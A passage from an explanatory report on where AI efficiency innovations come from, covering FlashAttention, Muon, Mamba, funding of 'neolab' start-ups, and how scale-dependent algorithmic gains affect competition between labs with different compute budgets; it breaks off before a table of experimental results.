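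FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, apart from rounding, so developers could adopt it without worrying that it might fail in a larger model. They only had to check that it ran faster. Barnett estimates that the original experiments used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The developers of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, built FlashAttention into it in 2023, so most people who trained transformers benefited without doing anything.

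FlashAttention established its inventors' reputations and made computation cheaper for everyone who trains or runs transformers. The biggest developers saved the most money, because the same percentage saving is worth more on a larger bill. Although FlashAttention came from outside the large firms, it strengthened the approach they already used by making the standard method cheaper and alternatives less able to compete.

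### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW scales the change for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed in late 2024, works on a whole matrix, or table, of parameters at once. The proposed change to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, using a few matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly.

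The idea had predecessors, including an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018 and theoretical work at MIT. Jordan made a version fast enough to be worth using. He tested it in the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR later used to compare people with agents. A run took eight H100s well under an hour, and Muon cut the record time by about a quarter. The contest gave someone without a large budget a fair comparison against a strong baseline, which most small experiments lack. Jordan announced the method in a blog post instead of a conference paper and later joined OpenAI.

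Results on small models are not enough for a lab to change the optimizer in an expensive run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, tested Muon at larger scale in early 2025 and found that to work well it needed a mechanism to keep parameters from growing too large and an adjustment to the size of its updates. Moonshot reported that, with these changes, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the compute. The company then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for any one token. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula for pre-training compute. Moonshot had to add another safeguard for this run because attention scores could grow out of control in a model of that size.

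Proving that Muon worked thus cost far more than finding it. Moonshot had good reason to spend the money, because halving the compute of a run matters a lot to a lab that cannot buy more chips. It published the details, so rivals with far more compute could use Muon too. Jordan's case fits the picture of the lone outsider better than any entry in Barnett's catalogue, which ends too early to include Muon. But the field could not be sure he was right until Moonshot had tested Muon on its own chips.

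### State-space models and Mamba

Muon changes how a transformer learns, while a state-space model replaces the attention operation. The model reads a text in order, updating a fixed-size summary with each token. Doubling the length of the text doubles the computation, whereas full attention would need about four times as much. Because the summary can't grow, it must lose some information, so the model may fail to recall an exact name or number from many pages earlier.

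Albert Gu and colleagues at Stanford developed the approach from 2020. In December 2023 Gu, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, published Mamba with Tri Dao, who had worked on FlashAttention. Mamba uses the content of each token to determine what to add to the summary and what to discard. Gu and Dao also arranged the calculation to run well on graphics chips, which reduces the handicap that Hooker called the hardware lottery. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters and did at least as well as transformers of similar size. A leading machine-learning conference rejected the paper, as the vision conference had rejected LeCun's.

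No developer has published a state-space model without attention that matches the best transformers at frontier size. The large tests have used hybrids of state-space and attention layers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jamba in 2024, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Nvidia has since used Mamba layers in its Nemotron models. The few attention layers recover exact details, while the many Mamba layers reduce the computation needed for long texts.

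The evidence for replacing attention is mixed. MiniMax's M1 model used a different method that needed similarly little compute, but the company returned to full attention for M2 in 2025 because it judged the more efficient methods not yet reliable enough. The closed labs do not publish their designs, so they could already be using state-space layers. Mamba is therefore an outside idea that has partly succeeded. So far it has mainly helped developers who need long inputs or low running costs, and whether it can scale alone is still open.

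### Small recursive models and the ARC puzzles

The most surprising results from small models in 2025 came on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 while he worked at Google. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are easy for most people but were difficult for language models for years.

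In June 2025, the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence said its new 27-million-parameter model solved about 40% of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps hidden. The foundation also found that the model's brain-inspired structure contributed little and that most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer many times.

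Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, simplified the method that October. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and repeatedly applies the same two-layer network to its draft answer. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37% and 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The comparison was imperfect, because her model was trained on the example grids of the puzzles it had to solve, though not on the answers, and it could only solve puzzles of this type. Some larger systems already scored higher.

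Frontier models have since passed the small ones by a wide margin. The ARC Prize Foundation has verified scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about half a dollar per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The small models showed that a narrow reasoning task can be solved with very little compute, but nobody has shown that their method produces a general-purpose model.

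### Compute, talent and credit

Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable innovations came from the organisations with the most compute. Its examples are language models based on the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, all from Google or OpenAI. The count of 36 innovations points the same way, since large companies introduced about three in five. The individual cases are more mixed:

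| Technique | Outside the large firms? | Outside the dominant community? | Short of compute? | Who tested it at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its inventors |
| Transformer | No | Partly | No | Google and OpenAI |
| FlashAttention | Yes | No | Yes | Any developer could check it |
| Muon | Yes | No | Yes | Moonshot AI |
| Mamba | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI21 Labs and Nvidia, in hybrids |
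| Tiny Recursive Model | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody so far |

These cases are not a random sample, and anyone looking for outsiders' successes can find some. Researchers propose many techniques that look good on a small model but don't help on a large one, so outsiders' success rate may be low even though their successes are important.

But a list of famous innovations will also be biased towards the richest labs, even if ideas come equally from everywhere. A technique usually becomes notable after somebody has made it work at scale, and only organisations with a lot of compute can do that.

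Whether an organisation counts as compute-rich also depends on the date. OpenAI has a lot of compute now, but in 2018 it was closer to an outside entrant. Its first GPT needed only eight chips, the same number the transformer paper used. Even so, Epoch AI considers it significant that compute-rich labs produced such innovations.

Talent could explain this better than compute. A firm that can buy many chips can also pay researchers well. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading firms also hire outsiders who have already succeeded, as Google did with the AlexNet team and OpenAI did with Jordan, and these researchers' later ideas then count as the work of a compute-rich lab.

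Compute matters most at the testing stage. Krizhevsky could prove his idea on two graphics cards, but a convincing test of Muon on a trillion-parameter model took a run some 75,000 times larger than all the experiments in the transformer paper combined. If tests keep needing more compute, outsiders will increasingly need a lab with many chips to adopt their ideas, and the labs with the most chips will choose which ideas to test. The exceptions will be techniques that can be checked without a large training run, like FlashAttention, and those that a smaller lab wants badly enough to test itself.

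## Start-ups funded to look for new approaches

A researcher whose idea is expensive to test no longer has to persuade a large lab to pay for the test. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford when he pitched Flapping Airplanes to investors in autumn 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, he had no product idea and no near-term plan to make money. In January 2026 the company had 11 employees and raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, months before its $1 billion round.

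Venture capital suits exploration because an investor can lose only the stake but can gain many times as much. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs to miss the frontier, but thinks one that reaches it may pay for a whole portfolio. This works only if the lab's valuation is low enough when the investor buys in. Leonis Capital (2026), another venture firm, compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is valued at $32 billion today and must raise $15 billion more before it sells anything. After later investors take their share, today's investor would get back about 2.5 times the stake. The other is valued at $1 billion, needs only $300 million more, and would return about 87 times the stake. If each lab either reached $100 billion or failed completely, the first investment would break even at a 40% chance of success and the second at a little over 1%.

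Leonis Capital finds that 90% of neolab funding goes to research that is costly to test, and only 8% to labs whose research is cheap to test and quick to sell. Some backers want more than a financial return. Jeff Bezos anchored the funding of Project Prometheus, and the British government's Sovereign AI fund owns part of Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab founded by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind.

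Nvidia has invested in 34 of the 119 labs on Leonis Capital's list, more than any venture firm. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest a reported $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and supply chips that would increase the lab's compute tenfold. Semafor's *Nvidia’s frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence* suggests that Nvidia was in effect paying for a customer, since much of the money will come back as chip orders. Nvidia gains from any successful idea that runs on its chips, so its money does little for approaches that the hardware lottery already puts at a disadvantage.

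### How many neolabs there are

Published counts differ by a factor of ten or more:

| Who counted | Labs | Money raised | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC Cafe, an Israeli fund, reported by Ámbito | 10 | $11.6 billion | Only each lab's latest large round |
| Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist (May 2026) | 12 | Over $29 billion | Labs valued above $1 billion with nothing to sell |
| The Economist, reported by Singh | 29 | $23 billion | Labs founded over two years |
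| Radical Ventures | Over 40 | $40 billion | Start-ups seeking long-term breakthroughs, mostly founded by researchers |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion since 2024 | All of these fields, plus robotics, drug discovery, defence and Chinese labs |

The Economist's total and Leonis Capital's differ fourfold because they include different numbers of firms; both work out to about $790 million per lab. Leonis Capital counts Mistral, a French developer with annual revenue of about $400 million, and Skild, a robotics company with $30 million. Neither would qualify as a start-up that does research before it has a product.

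A single firm can also change a funding total substantially. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* excludes any lab that sells something, yet its total is larger than The Economist's, mostly because of Project Prometheus. Its table shows that Project Prometheus raised $16.2 billion and the other eleven labs raised about $13 billion combined. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest list, with 86 labs, including Anthropic and DeepMind.

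None of these figures measures spending on untested approaches. The closest is Radical Ventures' subtotal of $15 billion for neolabs pursuing general intelligence, which is less than 4% of the nearly $400 billion the firm says the frontier labs have raised.

Most of the people who publish the counts have invested in the labs. Radical Ventures owns stakes in World Labs, Periodic Labs and several others, and it led Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round with Khosla Ventures, as Inc. Russia (2026) reports. Joshi and colleagues, who argue that specialised labs are the best investment, work for the venture firm NEA, which has backed several. These investors have a reason to describe the field as large and promising, but that does not make the funding totals wrong. Leonis Capital, which also invests in start-ups, is sceptical about many of the prices.

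### Why the founders left

The best-known reason for funding such start-ups is Sutskever's claim that AI has returned to an "age of research". He made it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he also said that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, and that the field had ended up with more companies than ideas. About his own work, he said only that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them.

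Jerry Tworek, who had led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do there. According to Sina's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an account of a long interview, Tworek had once believed that enough reinforcement learning would produce human-level AI, perhaps by 2025. Models then improved on tests without becoming equally reliable in real use. He concluded that labs were writing training tasks and test questions from the same idea of what a model should do, while real users asked for something else.

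in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026), a Greek summary of CNBC's reporting, quotes two investors who think that commercial pressure leaves researchers at the big labs less freedom, especially outside language models. One of them works for Eurazeo, which backed Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. Leonis Capital says that researchers leave when their conviction in an idea exceeds the compute their employer will give it. This fits with Anthropic giving up sales for every chip it keeps for research.

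Money and timing also motivate founders. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who raised $50 million for Inception Labs, told the Wall Street Journal that the upside was very large and that it was "now or never". Departing founders also have an incentive to describe their old employers as closed to new ideas, and the large labs have already tried several of the approaches that these start-ups are pitching to investors.

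### Four of the bets

**World models.** AMI Labs wants to build systems that learn how their surroundings respond to actions. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is the one behind Meta's V-JEPA 2. One network, the encoder E, compresses what the system sees now, x, into a list of numbers. A second network, P, takes that list and a proposed action a, and predicts the compressed form of what the system will see next, y. In simplified form, training shrinks the distance between

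P(E(x), a) and E′(y)

where E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The copy is there to prevent a trivial solution. If E could give every scene the same description, the prediction would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. To plan, a robot compares the predicted results of many possible actions with the description of its goal, and chooses the closest. Transformer reports that this works so far on fairly short, specific tasks. AMI Labs hopes that the same method will extend to abstract plans, such as how to enter a new market.

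**Data-efficient training.** A person who heard and read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would meet about 220 million words. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is very roughly 50,000 times as many words. The comparison is not quite fair, since people also see and touch things and inherit a brain shaped by evolution, but it suggests that far better learning methods are possible. In Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, an investor in the company argues that developers have used up the internet, so data rather than compute now limits scaling. If so, in the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data, the data term B·D^(−q) would stop shrinking however many chips a lab bought. A method that lowered B or raised q would shrink that term without more data.

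The premise that data is lacking is open to doubt. If OpenAI's published curve is right, its pre-training loss fell faster in 2026 than before, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. Developers can also generate training text with existing models. Flapping Airplanes is committed to the problem more than to any one solution, and Sequoia Capital expects it to try many ideas, each of which will probably fail.

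Inception Labs makes diffusion language models, which revise a whole block of tokens at once. An ordinary language model needs 1,000 passes through the network to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model needs 50 if it can finish the text in 50 rounds of revision. Each pass does more arithmetic, but a chip that generates one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and a diffusion model fetches them far less often. Quality is the hard part, because the tokens in a block have to agree with each other when none of them is yet settled.

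Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* suggests that start-ups might not face competition from large labs in this field, because the labs' one-token-at-a-time method is still improving so fast that they are unlikely to switch. However, Google has explored an alternative, building Gemini Diffusion in 2025.

**Learning after release.** Tworek founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped to lead pre-training for Google's Gemini. A finished model can currently pick up new information in two ways. A user can put the information in the prompt, but the model loses it when the conversation ends or the software shortens the text. A developer can train the model's parameters further, but this takes a lot of data and can damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants a network with a built-in learning procedure, so that it can learn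 from a few examples while in use and keep what it learns without the developer retraining it.

Anil's second complaint is that a transformer pushes each token through a fixed number of layers, usually a hundred or fewer, which limits how many consecutive steps it can spend on a hard question. Reasoning models get round this by writing out intermediate tokens, each of which gives the model another pass through the layers. He regards that as a patch, because the model has to produce the steps one at a time, which makes hard questions slow and expensive to answer. Both founders accept that a design is useless if it runs badly on real chips, and they do not insist on abandoning the transformer. Of the four bets, theirs comes closest to replacing the whole sequence of pre-training, post-training and inference, the kind of change that Henderson and Clark thought established firms would handle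 badly.

### What they have released

By late 2026 these start-ups had a thin track record. The Economist found that fewer than 35% of the 29 labs it examined sold anything and that slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. Sixteen of the 119 labs on Leonis Capital's list disclosed revenue.

The two largest releases came from labs that compete directly with the leaders. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* reports that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, a language model with 975 billion parameters, entered the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from several tests, in thirteenth place. Its score is about 25 since the index was revised. Reflection AI, which rents its chips for $150 million a month, released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026. It scored 30, against 54 for the model in fifth place. These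 scores are evidence that catching up by the usual route is hard, but they are little evidence about new approaches.

Inception Labs, which builds diffusion language models, has the clearest outside confirmation of a new approach. In 2025 Artificial Analysis measured its smaller Mercury Coder model at about 1,100 tokens a second on an H100 chip, several times as fast as ordinary models built for speed. On coding tests Mercury matched small, cheap models but not the best ones. The speed claim has held up, but whether diffusion can reach the frontier is untested.

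Other labs have offered only their own statements as evidence. Jeff Dean says that Discovery Loop's agents have completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement to its models and infrastructure, and that by some measures its staff are at least ten times as productive as people at their previous employers. Inc. Russia notes that there is no evidence yet of a system that can develop stronger models on its own. eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". He has shared no details, and Semafor objects that AI breakthroughs do not usually happen in secret. If he is right, SSI has finished its small experiments and is starting a much larger, more expensive one.

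FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has a median estimate of April 2031 for SSI to have a frontier model and June 2039 for AMI Labs. The ranges are very wide, running from November 2027 to July 2039 for SSI. FutureSearch thinks that OpenAI or Anthropic will have automated AI research and pulled far ahead by then, and that investing in a neolab is therefore a bet on slow progress. This is a serious objection to any plan that needs ten years. It applies less to Discovery Loop, which is trying to automate research, and FutureSearch concedes that AMI Labs could succeed without appearing on any leaderboard of text models.

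### Selling an idea to a leader

A neolab can be valuable without reaching the frontier, because it can sell what it finds. In 2003, Joshua Gans and Scott Stern argued that a start-up's best strategy depends on whether it can stop an established firm from using its idea, and whether it needs something that the established firm owns, such as factories or a sales force. A biotech company with a patented molecule can protect its idea but needs a large firm to run trials and sell the drug, so it usually licenses the molecule. A start-up that can't protect its idea and needs nothing from established firms should enter the market quickly, before they notice.

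A start-up that can't protect its idea and also needs the leader's assets is in a difficult position. As Arrow explained in his 1962 essay, a buyer will not pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but once the buyer knows, it has no reason to pay. Gans and Stern concluded that such a start-up can sell only to firms with a reputation for dealing fairly.

Most neolabs seem to be in this position. Rivals reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within months, and a new training method requires chips and customers, which the leaders already have. Joshi and colleagues observe that open-weight developers have copied every advance in model design from the past three years. They therefore recommend building labs around things that are harder to copy, such as specialist data or laboratory equipment that can check a model's answers.

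Prior Labs fits that advice. It makes models for tables of data, such as a company's sales records, and one of its founders, Frank Hutter, was also one of the two Freiburg researchers behind AdamW. It trains a transformer on millions of artificial tables so that the model can make predictions from a new table without further training. In tests reported in *Nature* in 2025, the model beat conventional methods on small tables, even when those methods had been tuned for hours. In May 2026 the German software company SAP bought Prior Labs and committed more than €1 billion to it. SAP has its own AI staff and a great many customers who keep data in tables, so the sale looks like Gans and Stern's biotech case.

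A sale of this kind rewards exploration, but it may also influence what start-ups explore. Kevin Bryan and Erik Hovenkamp showed in a 2020 model that start-ups hoping to be bought lean towards inventions that improve the leader's product, since the leader will pay the most for those. A founder who hopes to sell to a frontier lab therefore has more reason to improve the transformer than to replace it.

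### When the buyer ends the project

Companies can also buy an idea to stop its development. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tested this with data on more than 16,000 drug projects. Buyers that already had a drug for the same disease that worked in the same way were nearly a quarter less likely to continue developing the project they bought than buyers without such a drug. The difference was concentrated among buyers that faced little competition and whose own patents still had years to run, as the replacement effect predicts. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions.

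Several AI deals loosely resemble this. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, chiefly to license its models. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept that June, and Google with Character.ai in August. None of the three start-ups kept competing to build frontier models afterwards.

The details point to a motive other than suppressing rivals. Adept and Character.ai both cited the cost of training, so their projects might have ended anyway. The buyers also kept the staff working on AI, which they would not need to do just to suppress a rival. The Microsoft division that Suleyman went to run has since trained the company's MAI models, and Adept's former staff built a web-browsing agent for Amazon. Britain's competition regulator treated the Inflection deal as a merger but cleared it, partly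 because Inflection's chatbot had few users. Frontier labs also face strong competition, and Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found little sign that firms in such markets buy rivals to shut down their projects. Three deals can't settle the matter, and a proper test would need a list of what each buyer stopped working on.

A company can weaken a rival by hiring its staff, without making a deal. Thinking Machines Lab lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. It still released Inkling, but the departures alarmed investors in other neolabs.

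### Paying for people

Leonis Capital argues that neolab valuations mostly reflect the cost of hiring researchers. It says that probably only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run near the frontier, and that a high valuation helps a start-up offer them shares that compete with pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Globes (2026), an Israeli newspaper, describes a first round of $100 million or $200 million as a way to secure about fifteen researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can bid for them.

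Valuations have moved without any visible change in the research. Thinking Machines Lab sought a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, four times its previous one, but the round never closed. Sequoia Capital opened its post on Flapping Airplanes by saying that some founders are worth backing whatever they work on. The Inflection, Adept and Character.ai deals encourage this kind of investing, because an investor who expects a large firm to hire the team if the start-up fails has less need to judge the idea. Radical Ventures calls such a deal its "base" case, though it warns that some of these deals leave investors with little and that few natural buyers remain.

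Still, paying for people may be the only practical way to fund ideas that can't be patented and can't be described without giving them away. Radical Ventures also estimates that well over half of a neolab's spending goes to compute, not salaries, and a lab can't test a new method without compute. Flapping Airplanes avoids famous researchers and instead hires people who would otherwise have started a doctorate.

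A better reason to worry is that investors who pay for reputation will fund people with similar training. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Founders like these still belong to a community that shares their assumptions, so they may bring little of the disagreement that March thought an organisation needs. Tworek and LeCun do disagree with their former employers, but a founder who left mainly for a larger budget may train the same kind of model with fewer chips.

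## What an efficiency gain is and who benefits from it

To train the same kind of model as the leaders on fewer chips, a lab needs techniques that get more out of each chip. The leaders can usually adopt those techniques too, so a technique narrows the gap only if it saves proportionally less on a large run than on a small one. The most important technique of the past decade, the transformer, seems to have saved proportionally more on large runs.

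### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. When Moonshot AI reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the compute, it was reporting a gain of two. The gain can differ between small and large runs, so it has to be a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with

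C/f(C)

The scaling law shows when this function is constant. Suppose the reducible error is a·C^(−α) with the old method and b·C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the compute that the new method needs gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the technique saves the same proportion on every run. If the new exponent is larger, the error falls faster as compute grows, so the gain is scale-dependent and grows with compute. A technique with a smaller exponent would help small labs most, and above some run size it would be worse than the old method.

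### An estimated 22,000-fold gain

Most early estimates gave a single number. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that training an image classifier as good as AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the result depended heavily on the chosen level of accuracy. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that for 88% halved about every 20 days. Epoch AI explained that early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to match the best recent ones, so a demanding target makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress.

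In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated efficiency gains without choosing a target level of performance. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, recording each model's loss on standard texts, and fitted the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data. They assumed that better algorithms made each parameter and each token of data more effective by a constant percentage every year. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold, so larger runs contributed more than better algorithms.

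Their formula gives every model trained in the same year the same gain, whatever its size. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could change over time, and these predicted the loss of other models almost as well. The data are therefore consistent with researchers continually finding new improvements, but also with a few improvements becoming more valuable as training runs grew.

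### Testing the techniques one by one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They have revised the paper's figures since it first appeared in November 2025. They began with ablations, changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

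Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. Moving it from after each main operation to before it gave the largest gain from a single change, a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer gained a factor of 1.67, and rotary position embedding gained 1.44 over the method in the original transformer. Different schedules for the size of the training updates made less than 5% difference.

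The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute, but the measured gain was 7.9. They compare the difference to testing a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

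Earlier studies estimated the gains from three other improvements. Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, improve efficiency by a factor of about 2. Better data adds a factor of about 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens add about 1.6. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total gain of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

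### How the transformer's advantage grew

The missing factor could come from changes that help more on larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and tuned the size of the training updates for each design. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a scaling exponent to each series.

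The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these values in the formula for f(C), the transformer's gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The measurements are consistent with this. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

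An older transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The tested improvements since 2017 therefore seem to be worth about the same at every size, which fits the earlier finding that most new techniques leave the exponent unchanged.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold efficiency gain, dividing compute better between model size and data gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Together they give about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared logarithms, so that a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. By this measure, the first two changes, whose gains depend on compute, account for 88% of the total.

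This is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap could come from better data, smaller innovations they did not test, or errors in the exponents. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate the total gain since 2012 at about 20-fold. Computer hardware following Moore's law would have improved about 32-fold in ten years.

Measured progress also depends on which old method a researcher uses for comparison. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a gain that grows with compute looks the same as a gain that grows with time. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it shows no progress compared with ordinary transformers, because its gain over them stays constant at 2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a thought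 experiment. If everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of the training runs, an estimate like Ho's would still have shown algorithms getting better every year.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, quantifies this using an earlier version of Gundlach's results. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for runs that grew at the historical rate, doubling about every 7 months. For runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the transformer, so a lab that already had the transformer and never increased its compute would have improved far more slowly.

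### The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised using most of any extra compute to train a bigger model. DeepMind demonstrated its correction with Chinchilla. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both took the same compute to train, but Chinchilla trained on four times as much data.

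Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the mistake wasted, assuming that DeepMind's formula for the loss is correct and that developers had followed Kaplan's 2020 advice. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, that advice implies a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Under DeepMind's formula, the best use of the same compute is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, and a smaller run that followed the formula could match the 220-billion-parameter model's loss with about a seventh of the compute.

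The correction improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. At the sizes Kaplan's team could test, the two recipes give nearly the same result. Later researchers attributed the error to the small size of those models, a parameter count that left out part of each model, and a warm-up phase of fixed length. Nobody knows how closely developers followed the 2020 advice, so the historical gain may have been smaller. But Ho and colleagues separately calculated a gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their time, which agrees with Gundlach's 3.7 for 2023.

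### Two labs with different budgets

Suppose one lab can spend 10^24 FLOP on a training run and another can spend 10^25, and a new technique is worth a factor of 3 to the smaller lab. A lab's effective compute is the amount it would have needed with the old method to get the same result. How far apart the labs end up depends on how the gain changes with compute:

| | Smaller lab | Larger lab | Ratio |
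|---|---|---|---|
| Actual compute | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10 |
| Effective compute if the gain is constant | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Effective compute if the gain grows as C^0.1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 13 |
| Effective compute if the gain shrinks as C^(−0.1) | 3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8 |

The third row follows from the definition. A lab with budget B matches an old-method run of size C when C/f(C) = B. If f(C) is proportional to C^0.1, then B is proportional to C^0.9, so C is proportional to B^(1/0.9). Ten times the budget therefore gives 10^(1/0.9) ≈ 13 times the effective compute.

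A single gain of this kind does not change the competition much. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, the smaller lab's reducible error goes from 26% higher than the larger lab's to 29% higher. The transformer had a much stronger effect. With the measured exponents, a lab with ten times the compute of another has about 24 times as much effective compute once both switch from LSTMs to transformers.

In every row, the smaller lab is still three times better off than before, and its disadvantage lasts only as long as its compute is smaller. Once it can afford 10^25 FLOP, it will also get the 3.9 gain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with smaller budgets catch up over time, and concludes that an exponent-raising technique would not change its results, because it acts like a faster growth rate. But the model assumes that all developers share the gains from better algorithms.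 Followers would catch up more slowly if the leading labs kept their progress secret.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which better algorithms help only the larger of two labs. In its example, capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A is 10, labs with compute of 10 and 100 have capabilities of 100 and 1,000. If A rises to 100, the smaller lab stays at 100 because it doesn't have the compute to use the better algorithms, while the larger lab reaches 10,000. The paper presents this case only as an illustration, but it also calls Gundlach's evidence for scale dependence conclusive, which is too strong for a result based on such small models.

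### Finding, validating and profiting

Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from experiments that used little compute. The most valuable techniques may still need large runs, because his figures cover only the compute needed to find a technique. Confirming that it works in a large model can take far more, as it did for Muon, and a lab may need a different amount again to profit from it.

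In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish where a technique is discovered from who can profit from it. They call a technique compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only with a lot of compute, regardless of where it was discovered. From published results, they estimated that the transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture of experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and they classed both as compute-dependent. They estimated a factor of about 1.7 each for rotary position embedding and layer normalisation, which they classed as useful at any scale.

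They also trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without several techniques, and compared how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means that the technique wasted compute:

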